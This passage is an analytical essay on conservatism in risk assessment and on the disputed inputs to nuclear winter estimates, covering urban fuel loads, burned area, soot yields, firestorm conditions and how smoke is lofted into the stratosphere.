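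The appendix replies that if each input's 95th percentile is below its mean, stacking more inputs pushes the result further below the expected risk. This is correct, but a lognormal input's 95th percentile is below its mean only if it is more than about 220 times the median. The amount of water people drink is not that uncertain, though a choice of dose curve might be.

### Cautious overall, but not at every step

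Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe to operate. British operators must show that the plant can withstand specified faults, and regulators expect the analysis to be cautious. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the industry's guidance for its engineers, advises that the overall result must be cautious but that not every input has to be.

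The forum's rule of thumb is to set two inputs at about their 95th percentiles and all the others at their means. For five independent lognormal inputs, each with a 95th percentile three times its median, this gives a result at about the 97th percentile, compared with the 99.99th if all five are set high. With ten such inputs the result is still at about the 97th, so the rule mostly keeps long chains from looking worse than short ones. The forum recommends best estimates throughout when calculating the probability of an accident.

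The guide also describes how excessive caution can make a plant more dangerous. Designers of one facility gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid it might hold. The tank got too cold, so the operators shut down two of the coils. A later review found that if an idle coil had leaked, radioactive liquid could have filled it and then flowed out past the shielding when operators restarted the coil. Nobody received an unusual dose, but the hazard existed only because of the cautious design. Overestimated accident risks can also lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to additional radiation.

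One operator routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate, and for doses from material inside the body the worst case was about 200 times the best estimate. When the operator reviewed the assumptions, it found the "best estimate" so cautious that it judged that figure suitable as the cautious one.

### Bounds and forecasts

An upper bound is useful for ruling dangers out. In the 1980s the EPA used all its standard cautious assumptions to estimate the cancers caused by several dozen airborne toxic substances, and got fewer than 2,000 cases a year. That was less than a quarter of 1% of the 850,000 cancers that Americans developed annually. If the assumptions really were cautious, the true number was even smaller, and nobody needed to know by how much. A bound of 200,000 would have shown only the need for a better estimate.

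A bound becomes misleading when people read it as a forecast. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that "as many as" 5,300 of the 22 million preschool children in the United States might develop cancer because of Alar, a chemical used on apples. Finkel calls this a cautious estimate, but without the words "as many as" it becomes a prediction. The 1994 appendix, which favoured caution, criticised the EPA for a similar mistake. The agency implied that its results were 95th percentiles, but each result combined several inputs that were all set about that high, so it might have been more cautious than the label suggested.

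Replacing cautious values with best estimates can lead readers to make the opposite mistake and treat a central estimate as an upper bound. In 1987 the EPA cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It relied on an industry model with 46 biological inputs, each set at its best estimate. Two government scientists then varied all 46 over plausible ranges and ran the model 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of their results was about 1.5 times the EPA's original figure. The new number might have been a fair central estimate, but as an upper bound it would have been too low by a factor of about 13.

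Both Finkel and his opponents wanted assessors to report a range with probabilities, so that readers could see where any single number fell. US practice has moved partly in that direction. The EPA traditionally used single-number estimates, but in May 1997 it adopted a policy of accepting probabilistic methods when assessors supply adequate supporting data. One of its regional offices recommends giving several descriptions of the risk at Superfund sites. The office's guidance takes an EPA estimate of about 1 in 880 for the lifetime cancer risk from contaminated wells and shows how to replace each fixed exposure value with a distribution. But cautious single values remain the starting point. As of February 2026, the default settings in RAIS, an online risk calculator hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, still represented a "reasonable maximum exposure" and followed the EPA's Superfund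 methods.

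## From warheads to smoke: fuel, burned area and soot yield

The EPA's critics could argue about its cautious choices one at a time because each step had its own number. The early links of the nuclear winter chain can be taken apart the same way. To compare estimates of the soot from burning cities, the National Academies use a formula that Seiler and Crutzen published in 1980 for the burning of forests and grassland:

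soot emitted = area burned × fuel loading × combustion completeness × emission factor

The burned area depends on how many weapons explode, where they explode and how much ground each one sets alight. The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), an earlier study from the same institution, accounts for this in its version of the formula by replacing the area with explosive yield multiplied by the area ignited per megaton.

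### The 1983 baseline

In 1983 Richard Turco, Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues published the study that gave nuclear winter its name. The study is known as TTAPS, after their initials. Most of the urban smoke in its baseline war came from two kinds of land, and the National Academies list the inputs for each.

| | City centres | Other urban and suburban land |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 12,000 km² | 230,000 km² |
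| Fuel loading | 100 kg/m² | 30 kg/m² |
| Share of fuel burned | 100% | 50% |
| Fuel burned | 1,200 Tg | 3,450 Tg |
| Smoke per kg of fuel, after early rainout | 11 g | 34 g |
| Smoke | about 14 Tg | about 116 Tg |
| Soot, at 30% of the smoke | about 4 Tg | about 35 Tg |

The products match the published totals to within rounding. A third urban source, 300 Tg of oil and gas that burned more slowly, added about 7.5 Tg of soot and brought the urban total to about 46 Tg. In the study, only about 3.5 Tg of this reached the stratosphere.

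City centres supply only about a tenth of the soot in the table, although their inputs, in the first column, are the most alarming, with 100 kg of fuel per square metre, all of which burns. Halving both the fuel load and the fraction burned there would remove 3 Tg out of 39. The suburbs affect the total much more because they cover 19 times the area, and their inputs look far more ordinary.

### How many weapons, and where they land

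According to the National Academies, the major studies of 1975, 1985 and 2019 all assumed that the countries at war would use half of their weapons. The 1985 study explained that enemy strikes would destroy some weapons before launch, defences would stop others, some would fail, and commanders would hold some back. It described the assumption as likely to be right to within a factor of 2, a wide margin that includes use of the whole arsenal.

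Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, came closer to assuming that every warhead would be used. They modelled a war with about 50 Hiroshima-sized warheads on each side because that was roughly the size of the smallest known arsenals. Their best estimates at the time were 52 warheads for Pakistan and 85 for India, so Pakistan would have had to deliver almost its entire stock. They acknowledged that small nuclear states might not be able to do this, but noted that such states keep building more weapons. The National Academies put the two stockpiles at 170 and 160 in 2024, so the high-end assumption of 2007 is now a moderate one, with a hundred warheads making up less than a third of the total.

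Twelve years later, *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) explicitly deducted weapons that would not explode over urban areas. It assumed that each country would have 250 weapons in 2025. In its scenario, India keeps 100 back to deter China, about 15% of the rest fail, and 25 hit isolated targets with little to burn, which leaves 100 for Pakistan's urban areas. Pakistan loses 15% of its 200 longer-range weapons to failures and uses 20 on isolated targets, which leaves 150 for India's urban areas. Half of the combined arsenal therefore explodes over urban areas. These deductions look reasonable, but the arsenals grew to only about two-thirds of the assumed size.

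Using all of an arsenal instead of half doubles the soot, but the choice of targets can change it much more. In the National Academies report's regional scenario, only 20 of the 150 warheads explode in or next to urban areas, compared with 250 for Toon's group. In the report's war between the United States and Russia, 400 of the 2,000 warheads do. The committee assumed that each side would aim mainly at military targets, most of them outside cities, while Toon's group assumed that many military targets, such as bases, refineries and airfields, are inside cities.

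War plans are secret, so there is little evidence for Toon's 250 urban warheads, and the committee's 20 are no better established. The committee attached no probabilities to its scenarios and said that the number of warheads could be more than double its figures or less than half. Still, the two assumptions differ by a factor of more than 12, which is larger than any of the disagreements about fire.

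### Area: Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Nuclear weapons have burned only two cities. According to the National Research Council, the roughly 12-kiloton Hiroshima bomb burned about 13 square kilometres, and the roughly 20-kiloton Nagasaki bomb burned about 7. That is 1.1 square kilometres per kiloton at Hiroshima and 0.35 at Nagasaki.

The Rutgers and Colorado group starts from the area burned at Hiroshima and scales it in proportion to yield. Bean objects to both the starting point and the scaling. Citing the US government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, he says that the burned area at Nagasaki was only a quarter of Hiroshima's despite a similar yield. In the 1985 figures, it was about half, or a third per kiloton. In both cases, the group chose the higher of the two observations.

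The difference arose because hills shaded large parts of Nagasaki from the flash. Where nothing blocked the light, the fires reached about as far as the line where the flash delivered 10 calories per square centimetre, roughly the same as at the edge of the burned area in Hiroshima. Hiroshima is therefore a reasonable guide to a flat city on a clear day, but using it for every city overstates the total.

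Bean adds that Japanese cities of the 1940s were unusually flammable. The Tokyo raid of March 1945 burned 41 square kilometres with 1,665 tons of bombs, while 3,900 tons burned about 6.5 square kilometres of Dresden. But the National Academies put the area of the Dresden firestorm at 20.7 square kilometres. With that figure, the Tokyo raid burned about five times as much area per ton of bombs as the Dresden raid, rather than 15 times, which still supports Bean's point but less strongly.

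Bean argues that the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the damaged area grows more slowly than the yield. He thinks scaling up from Hiroshima in direct proportion to yield overstates the area burned by a 400-kiloton warhead by a factor of 3 if blast damage governs the spread of fire, and by a factor of 2 if direct ignition does.

He is right about blast, but the area that receives a given dose of heat grows in direct proportion to the yield, because in clear air the heat on each square centimetre falls with the square of the distance. The National Research Council gives figures for both effects.

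| Yield | Area per kiloton with at least 20 cal/cm² of heat | Area per kiloton with heavy blast damage (5 psi) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 0.30 km² | 1.4 km² |
| 100 kilotons | 0.30 km² | 0.30 km² |
| 1 megaton | 0.25 km² | 0.14 km² |

Large weapons also release their heat more slowly, which makes it less effective at starting fires. Shredded newspaper ignites at about 4 calories per square centimetre from a 35-kiloton explosion but needs about 6 from one of 1.4 megatons. Proportional scaling is therefore slightly too high for fires started by the flash and much too high for those that depend on blast damage. Bean's factor of 2 for direct ignition is probably somewhat too large.

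The 1985 committee assumed that mass fires need 20 calories per square centimetre, rather than scaling from Hiroshima, and adopted a burned area of 0.25 square kilometres per kiloton. It called this figure "quite conservative", meaning low, compared with Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, an international review of the early studies, agreed that the figure might be too low. They noted that a rival estimate by Crutzen, Galbally and Brühl used 0.375, and that the two bombings correspond to between 0.3 and 1.2.

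For a 15-kiloton bomb, the 1985 rule gives just under 4 square kilometres, close to a quarter of the Hiroshima area. Bean takes the same fraction from Nagasaki, though the committee derived it differently. The full Hiroshima area is therefore a high-end value, although one city did burn that much, and a quarter of it is a low-end value because both bombings burned more than that by the 1985 figures.

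Assumptions about overlapping fires and the height of explosions also affect the total area burned in a large war. The 1985 study divided its urban fire area by 1.5 because neighbouring explosions would burn some of the same ground, and Crutzen and his colleagues allowed for a threefold overlap. In the paper that Bean criticises, the warheads are far enough apart that their fires never overlap. Height matters because a one-megaton weapon would start fires over about 150 square kilometres if it exploded on the ground and 250 if it exploded in the air. The 2019 paper uses only air bursts over urban areas, while in the National Academies' large war, 150 of the 400 urban warheads explode at or near the surface.

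### Fuel: eleven tonnes per person

Nobody has surveyed the burnable contents of most of the world's cities, but population maps exist for all of them. In 2007 Toon and colleagues therefore estimated fuel from population. They took an estimate of all the flammable material in the developed world, checked it against building surveys, and settled on 11 tonnes per person. Multiplying by population density gives the fuel loading:

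fuel loading (kg/m²) = 0.011 × people per square kilometre

A district with 1,300 people per square kilometre would have about 14 kg of fuel per square metre, and one with 20,000 would have 220 kg. *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, by Toon, Robock and Turco in Physics Today, later added a fixed 8 kg per square metre for fuel that is present however few people live there.

The national totals support the rule reasonably well. Figures reproduced by Pittock and colleagues give about 14 tonnes of wood, paper and similar material per resident for cities in the developed world in the early 1980s. This is a weak check, since both figures come from estimates of the same stock of material.

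Surveys of buildings give much lower fuel loadings than nuclear winter studies often use. The National Academies cite 1991 work by Bush and colleagues, who catalogued the structure and contents of American buildings and worked out how densely they stand in different kinds of city. They found loadings of 14 to 21 kg per square metre across whole US urban areas. In residential areas, loadings ranged from 7.7 in the South to 23.3 in the Northeast. The 1985 committee had used an average of 40, weighting city cores with several hundred kilograms per square metre against suburbs with as little as 5.

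Published fuel loads differ partly because some researchers divide the mass of fuel by the area the buildings cover and others divide it by the area of the whole district. American residential buildings hold 134 kg of fuel per square metre of ground they cover. But they cover less than 10% of the land in residential districts, so the district average is 13 kg per square metre. Industrial buildings hold 225 kg per square metre and cover about 20% of the land, which gives a district average of 44.

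Surveys outside the United States usually measure fuel per square metre of floor inside a building. In Kanpur, in northern India, homes averaged 30 kg and offices 19 kg. Streets and gaps between buildings make the loading for a whole city lower than such figures, while extra storeys make it higher. If five-storey blocks with 30 kg per square metre on each floor covered 40% of the ground, the city's loading would be 60 kg per square metre. The Toon group modelled a war in South Asia, where converting floor measurements to a city loading requires guesses about building height and spacing.

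The per-person rule also hides large differences within a single city. Frishcosy, Wang and Xi (2021), whose results the National Academies report, divided Washington, DC, into ten kinds of land use and found between 3.2 and 37.9 tonnes of fuel per person. The rule's 11 tonnes is about 3.4 times the lowest figure, and the highest figure is about 3.4 times the rule's. This suggests that the rule isn't a pessimistic extreme, though it doesn't show that 11 tonnes is the city's average. The rule could be about right for a whole country but wrong by a factor of three for a neighbourhood.

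Such errors would tend to cancel over hundreds of randomly placed fires, but Toon's group places its fires in city centres. It concludes that small weapons aimed there would make 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as earlier studies of full-scale war had estimated, partly because much of the explosive power in those studies fell outside cities. In the 1985 baseline, only 1,500 of 6,500 megatons were for targets in or near large cities.

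A loading of 40 kg per square metre is high for a whole American city, about twice the surveyed average, but low for a dense centre. A loading of 14 is at the bottom of the surveyed averages and would be a strange choice for a downtown target. The right value for the dense districts of South Asian cities is unknown. The 11-tonne figure came from the developed world, and people in poorer cities may own much less that can burn. The 2007 paper noted that the figure needs adjusting for other regions.

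### How much of the fuel burns

No one has good data on combustion completeness in urban fires, so researchers have picked round numbers. The 1985 committee used 75%, and two other studies in the National Academies survey used 50%. The survey's summary table also lists 19% for TTAPS, which matches neither the 100% nor the 50% in the baseline described above. In 2019 Toon's group assumed that everything within the original fire zone burns in a firestorm, and that half of it burns in a fire that spreads with the wind.

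The wartime record suggests that a high share of the fuel burns. The National Research Council reports that the mass fires of the Second World War gutted nearly all the buildings inside the fire zones and consumed the combustible material, and that burning was nearly complete at Hiroshima. These accounts come from inspections of the ruins rather than measurements of fuel before and after the fires, but they are the closest evidence there is.

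Modern concrete buildings are the main reason to expect less fuel to burn. A nuclear blast can collapse them onto their contents, and the rubble shields what it covers. Glasstone and Dolan's handbook, which Bean cites, suggests that rubble may reduce the initial fires by up to 30–40% in some cases. It is unclear whether the buried material burns later. Measured wildfires burn between 47% and 81% of the available fuel, depending on the vegetation, but the comparison is imperfect because tree trunks in the open don't hold heat the way the inside of a building does.

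Complete burning is the physical maximum, so assuming it cannot underestimate how much fuel burns. This assumption may be nearly right for a firestorm among timber buildings, while the conventional middle value of half has little evidence behind it. The two sides differ at this step by at most a factor of about two, unless rubble smothers far more fuel than anyone has suggested.

### Soot per kilogram of fuel

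Toon's group assumed in 2019 that a city fire emits 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel burned. The National Academies compare this figure with measurements from other fires.

| What burns | Soot per kg of fuel |
|---|---|
| Forests | about 0.5 g |
| Garbage | 1.4 g |
| Buildings | 7.7 g |
| Crude oil at sea (*Deepwater Horizon* spill) | 39 to 53 g |

The figure of 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel comes from Holder and colleagues' 2023 review of structure fires. The 2019 assumption is 2.6 times as high. The Los Alamos simulations turn all the burned fuel into soot, which is equivalent to 1,000 grams per kilogram.

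The best argument for a figure higher than 7.7 is that oil and materials made from it, such as plastics, give off far more soot than wood, which contains oxygen and burns relatively cleanly. Crutzen, Galbally and Brühl assumed that construction wood turns 1.5% of its mass into smoke, a third of it soot, while oil and asphalt turn 7% into smoke that is 70% soot. Pittock and colleagues' figures work out to about 5 grams of soot per kilogram for wood, 40 for plastics and 49 for oil and asphalt. The 1980s figure for oil is well within the range that researchers later measured over the Gulf of Mexico.

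A city's average soot yield therefore depends on its mix of materials. Pittock and colleagues put the ratio of synthetic materials to wood products at roughly 1 to 10. A fire with that mix would emit about 8 grams of soot per kilogram burned, almost the same as the modern figure for buildings. Oil and asphalt would have to make up about a third of everything that burned for the average to reach 20 grams.

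This is plausible around a refinery, a port or a fuel depot, all of which are likely targets. The developed world also had about 700 million tonnes of asphalt in its urban roads and roofs, though nobody knows how much of a road surface would burn. The assumption is much less plausible for a residential district. Plastics have made up a growing share of people's belongings since the 1980s, so the old mix burns a little too cleanly to represent a modern city.

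Soot yield also depends on how the fire burns. Smouldering produces almost no soot, because soot forms only in hot flames, and a shortage of air changes how completely the carbon burns. Most measurements for urban materials come from small test fires, often in enclosures, and the results vary widely. Researchers have measured the soot from large wildfires many times, but Pittock and colleagues found no figures for the smoke from the fires at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The available estimates are therefore 7.7 grams as a central value for ordinary buildings and 20 as a high-end value for a mixed city, but the yield from a mass fire in a city is unknown.

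The higher figure also isn't standard in the field. In TTAPS, the two urban lines together give about 8.4 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel after early rainout. The 1985 committee's inputs give 8 grams before rainout and 4 after it. If Toon's group had used the 1985 soot yield with its own fuel and area, its 2019 estimate would have been 60% lower.

Two of the early studies show how matching totals can hide disagreement about the inputs. The National Research Council assumed that 7,500 million tonnes of fuel would burn in a nuclear war, while Crutzen and his colleagues assumed 2,700 million. But Crutzen's group estimated about twice as much soot per kilogram of fuel, because more of their estimate came from detailed figures for oil and plastics, and they assumed that rain would remove a third of the smoke instead of half. Both studies ended with 30 Tg of soot in the atmosphere, so a reader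 who saw only the totals might have taken the match as confirmation, even though the fuel estimates differed by a factor of nearly three.

### One city calculated twice

Suppose a single Hiroshima-sized bomb explodes over a city. One analyst chooses the higher value for each of the four terms, and another chooses the lower.

| Term | Higher value | Lower value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 13 km² (high-end) | 3.25 km² (low-end) | 4 |
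| Fuel loading | 40 kg/m² (high for a whole US city, low for a dense centre) | 14 kg/m² (low end of US averages) | 2.9 |
| Share burned | 100% (the maximum) | 50% (conventional; true value unknown) | 2 |
| Soot per kg | 20 g (high-end) | 7.7 g (central for buildings) | 2.6 |
| Soot from the city | 10,400 tonnes | 175 tonnes | 59 |

The first analyst estimates 520,000 tonnes of fuel and assumes all of it burns. The second estimates 45,500 tonnes and assumes half of it burns. Their answers differ by a factor of about 60, even though no single disagreement is larger than a factor of 4 and each analyst could cite a published source or a recorded fire for every choice.

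The result is sensitive to the disputed Nagasaki figure. If the second analyst used the 7 square kilometres from the 1985 study, the gap would shrink to a factor of 28.

Even with the quarter, a factor of 60 exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be high or all be low together. If they were independent and lognormal, and each pair of values marked the same low and high percentiles, the range between those percentiles for the product would span a factor of about 8. But fuel loading and combustion completeness are probably not independent. A loading of 14 kg per square metre is far below the roughly 40 that one common rule of thumb requires for a firestorm, and without a firestorm less of the fuel is likely to burn. Low values of the two would then tend to occur together, making the range wider than a factor of 8. Concrete would tend to narrow it, because a dense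 modern centre can hold a lot of fuel but also bury much of it.

The higher value for fuel loading is below what Toon's group assumed. A hundred cities at 10,400 tonnes each would emit about 1 Tg of soot, but the group's best-known simulation of a hundred-bomb war puts 5 Tg into the atmosphere. Reaching 5 Tg with Hiroshima-sized fires, complete burning, 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel and a fifth of the soot lost to rain would take about 240 kg of fuel per square metre. At the rule's 11 tonnes of fuel per person, that means about 22,000 people per square kilometre. The crowded cores of the largest South Asian cities are that dense, so the figure isn't absurd. But it assumes that the bombs fall on such districts and that the per-person rule holds there, although the rule came from very different places. The targeting assumption therefore makes the soot estimate depend most on the per-person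 rule in the districts where evidence for it is weakest.

Critics who say the soot estimate is biased high have the stronger case on soot yield and on the use of Hiroshima as the model for every city, and probably on how completely concrete cities would burn. Their case is weaker on fuel per person, where the group's figure is near the middle of the range for the one city that researchers have studied closely. The largest disagreement is over how many of the warheads would hit cities, a question of strategy that better fire measurements would not settle.

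Soot tonnage alone is also a poor guide to the effect on climate. The National Academies cite two estimates of the soot that wildfires and other vegetation fires emit worldwide each year, 1.9 and 3.9 Tg, which are comparable to the total from a hundred burning cities. But according to the National Research Council, almost all of the smoke from everyday burning enters the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. A city fire would have to send its soot much higher to have a lasting effect.

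## From smoke to the stratosphere: fire behaviour and lofting

How long soot affects the climate depends on how high it rises. Most smoke particles last about a week in the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, but one to several years in the stratosphere. The boundary between the two layers, the tropopause, is about 7 kilometres up at the poles and more than twice as high at the equator.

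Smoke lasts in the stratosphere because little there can remove it. The air is too dry for rain. Ozone absorbs sunlight and makes the air warmer with height, and warm air above cooler air resists mixing. Smoke particles also fall slowly. According to the National Academies, a particle a tenth of a micrometre across falls about 8 centimetres a day in still air at ground-level pressure.

A small share of a fire's soot can matter more than the rest if it reaches the stratosphere. Suppose soot lasts four years there and a week at lower altitudes. If 1% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, it accounts for about twice as many tonne-days in the air as the other 99%.

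Researchers also disagree about how long stratospheric soot would last. Mills and colleagues calculated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. After five years, 56% would remain at the slowest of these rates and 29% at the fastest. The Livermore scientists found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that the loss of sunlight would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in previous simulations.

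### Three sources of lift

A fire heats the air above it, and the hot air rises until it is no warmer than its surroundings. Two atmospheric scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated how hot a plume must be to reach the stratosphere this way. Rising dry air expands and cools by about 10°C per kilometre, while the temperature of the surrounding air typically falls by about 6°C per kilometre. The difference between them therefore shrinks by about 4°C per kilometre. To climb from a height of 1 kilometre to a tropical tropopause at 15 kilometres, the plume must start nearly 60°C warmer than its surroundings.

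That figure assumes the plume mixes with no outside air. Mixing makes little difference to a plume from a fire 10 kilometres in radius, but one from a fire 1 kilometre in radius would have to start about 300°C warmer. In the Berkeley simulations, the plumes were only about 20–30°C warmer than their surroundings at that height. Even a very large and intense fire reached only about half the temperature it needed.

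The second source of lift is moisture. As the plume rises and cools, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which keeps the plume buoyant. Ordinary thunderstorms reach the tropopause this way with far less heat at the ground than a burning city would supply. Large wildfires can create their own thunderclouds, called pyrocumulonimbus. But the moisture that lifts smoke can also wash it out as rain, and the National Academies list this removal among the major unknowns.

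Sunlight provides the third source. Soot absorbs it and warms the surrounding air, which can keep rising for weeks after the fire is out. Robock and colleagues relied on this effect in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) to carry smoke from subtropical cities into the high stratosphere. The fire doesn't have to lift the smoke all the way. In simulations by Toon's group, smoke that started 3.5 to 7 kilometres below the tropopause reached the stratosphere. Smoke near the ground is much less likely to get there, because rain may remove it first.

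How fast sunlight lifts smoke depends on what the smoke contains. Some simulations of nuclear war treat stratospheric smoke as pure soot, which rises extremely fast, goes higher and stays up longer. Real smoke also contains organic material, which absorbs less light. Yu and colleagues, whose work the National Academies cite, reproduced the observed rise of Australian wildfire smoke with a mixture that was only about 2.5% soot. City smoke probably contains more soot than that (the 1983 baseline used 30% for most urban fires), but pure soot is a high-end assumption.

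The same models also contain an optimistic assumption. The atmospheric model that Mills and several other groups used replaces stratospheric air faster than observations suggest in many regions, which by itself would probably make it understate how long smoke would last.

### When a firestorm forms

The National Academies give four conditions for a firestorm, which go back to a 1965 study of wartime fires:

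- at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre
- at least half of the structures burning at the same time
- wind below 3.6 metres per second, or about 13 km/h
- a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres

Unstable air also makes a firestorm more likely. The limits on fuel and area come from a handful of fires, so they are uncertain. The fuel threshold of about 40 kg per square metre is the estimated loading at Hiroshima, 39 kg, while estimates for Hamburg run from 146 to 195. Hiroshima's is the lightest load known to have sustained a firestorm, but nobody has shown that a lighter one would fail to. The smallest firestorm of the war, at Darmstadt, covered 3.9 square kilometres, three times the minimum area.

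The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Most studies assume that every detonation starts a firestorm. This is a high-end assumption, since only one of the two atomic bombings started one and many urban districts hold too little fuel. The committee considers both a firestorm and a conflagration (a fire whose front moves with the wind) possible after a nuclear explosion.

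Soot could reach the stratosphere even without a firestorm. Some wildfires with moving fronts have put smoke there directly, and sunlight can lift smoke that starts in the middle or upper troposphere, although researchers used to assume that smoke from conflagrations stays low and soon rains out. Toon's group argues that conflagrations and firestorms may burn similar amounts of fuel and send smoke to similar heights. An analyst who multiplied the soot by the probability of a firestorm, and counted every other fire as harmless, would underestimate the soot reaching the stratosphere.

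### The Los Alamos simulation

Most studies before 2018 started their climate models with smoke at an assumed height. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, the Los Alamos team tried to calculate that height. They modelled how the nuclear fireball grew and rose, then how fire spread through a built-up area and its smoke rose, and finally how the soot moved around the world. Simulating 40 minutes of the fire took 5,000 processors about 96 hours.

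As a check, the team also put the Rutgers and Colorado group's 5 Tg of soot into their own global model at the same height, and got similar changes in temperature and rainfall. The disagreement therefore came from how much soot each group started with and how high they put it, not from their climate models.

In the team's own fire simulations, the war produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, nearly all of which stayed below 12 kilometres. The team also simulated a case in which the blast reduced buildings to rubble, which slows burning. Those fires emitted 3.2 Tg, of which about 0.2 Tg, or 6%, rose above 12 kilometres.

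The Los Alamos team's 3.7 Tg of soot and the other group's 5 Tg are similar amounts from very different fires. That team counted all the burned fuel as soot, so its 3.7 Tg came from only 3.7 million tonnes of fuel. At Toon's later figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, and with a fifth of the soot lost to rain, 5 Tg would require about 310 million tonnes. That is more than 80 times as much fuel, and burning it would release roughly 80 times as much heat.

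The team acknowledged that this worst-case soot yield was 10 to 100 times too high. The high yield offsets the light fuel load in the soot total, but it adds no heat to lift the smoke. It also makes the 0.2 Tg too high for the fire they simulated. At a yield of 20 grams per kilogram, the total would be about 0.004 Tg, close to the bottom of the range that Pinsent used. The Los Alamos result is therefore an upper bound on soot only if the team's fuel load and plume height are right.

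Robock, Toon and Bardeen disputed both. They pointed out that the simulated district was in suburban Atlanta and that its burning area held an average of about 9 kg of fuel per square metre, less than a quarter of the firestorm threshold. They also objected to the simulation's completely dry air and short duration. The fire at Hamburg peaked two to three hours after the bombing and burned for five or six hours, and the fire at Hiroshima followed a similar course.

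In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team reported further simulations with more fuel, one at about the firestorm threshold and another at 726 kg per square metre. With the heaviest load, the fires emitted about 24 Tg of soot, of which 1.5 Tg (6.4%) rose above 12 kilometres, almost the same share as before. If a light fuel load had been the main reason the smoke stayed low, the share should have risen sharply.

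This is the team's best evidence on fuel, but most of the fuel had evidently not burned when the simulation ended. The fuel load was about 80 times as heavy as in the original simulation, while the soot increased only about 7.5 times. The team defended the short run by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes out early. That is plausible for a light fuel load that burns out in an hour or so, but harder to accept for a fire that still has most of its fuel.

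The team agreed that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one is unlikely anyway in the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. This is a stronger objection than their assumption of a light fuel load, because concrete and rubble could keep the share of buildings burning at the same time below half, even where there is plenty to burn. But the argument has not been tested directly, because no nuclear weapon has hit a modern concrete city.

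### Adding moisture

The Berkeley scientists tested the effect of moisture by recreating the Los Alamos atmosphere, estimating the size and heat of its fire, and simulating the plume with and without water vapour. The dry plume levelled off at about 5 kilometres. At 70% relative humidity, the same fire sent smoke to the tropopause at 12 kilometres. The smoke reached at least that height whenever the humidity was above 50%, and it behaved much as it did in dry air only when the humidity was 20% or less.

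Other researchers have found the same pattern. When the Livermore scientists switched off the heat from condensation in their model, the height at which soot collected dropped from about 15 kilometres to 8. A Colorado team, including Toon and Bardeen, ran 20 simulations of fires burning up to 13 kg of logging debris per square metre. The table gives their results for a fire with a radius of 2 kilometres in light wind.

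| Relative humidity | Smoke above 9 km | Smoke above 12 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 22.9% | 2.2% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 13.6% |

A little moisture slightly reduced the share of smoke that stayed high, because rain formed and carried some of it down. At 75% humidity, however, the share above 12 kilometres was almost 30 times as large as in dry air. None of these fires became a firestorm, and the model left out the lifting of smoke by sunlight, so a burning city could send more smoke that high. But both the Colorado and the Berkeley simulations used the same relative humidity at every height, although air well above the ground is often drier, and neither fully represented how rain removes soot.

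Wind mattered almost as much as moisture. In dry air, a wind of 2.5 metres per second allowed about 12% of the smoke from the smaller fire to rise above 9 kilometres. At 5 metres per second the share was 0.7%, and at 10 it was 0.02%. The wind speed in the firestorm conditions, 3.6 metres per second, lies between 2.5 and 5, where the share drops sharply. For a fire with a radius of 4 kilometres, the share fell only from 3.5% to 3.1% between the same two speeds. The Los Alamos team used a surface wind of 2.4 metres per second, so the objection to their winds looks weaker than the objection to their dry air.

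The evidence contradicts Los Alamos most clearly on moisture, where Livermore, which also designs weapons, agrees with the university scientists. The 6% share is therefore a low-end value for a city in humid air, though it may suit a city in a very dry season.

Moisture alone may not lift smoke to the stratosphere if the fire is weak. In Livermore's simulations, smoke from fires that burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre rose only 2 to 4 kilometres and had no effect on global climate. When the fires burned 160 kg per square metre, about the estimated load at Hamburg, soot from a hundred of them reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface.

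The first of these results seems to conflict with the Berkeley one, since the Los Alamos fire had about the same fuel load and its smoke reached 12 kilometres in humid air. The difference is probably due to how fast the fuel burned. The Berkeley scientists assumed it burned in about an hour, which gives 40 kilowatts of heat per square metre, while Livermore's weakest fire produced about 10. At that rate, 10 kg of wood per square metre would last about four hours. Estimates of plume height therefore also depend on how quickly a city burns, which nobody has measured for a modern city.

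### Evidence from wildfires

Wildfires offer the best observations of smoke entering the stratosphere. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 as it climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. The smoke kept rising weeks after it had left the fires, which is evidence that sunlight can lift it. Katich and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found that pyrocumulonimbus clouds supply up to a quarter of the soot and organic particles in the lower stratosphere.

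The National Academies committee used the Australian fires to estimate what share of a large fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere. It estimated the total smoke at 7.5 ± 5 Tg from satellite measurements of carbon gases. Three research groups had estimated the mass that reached the stratosphere at 0.4, 0.9 and 2.1 Tg, an average of 1.1 Tg. The committee drew values at random from the distributions for both quantities and divided the stratospheric mass by the total. The average share was 28%, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points.

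That average is much higher than the ratio of the central estimates (1.1 divided by 7.5, or about 15%) because draws with very little total smoke produce very large shares.

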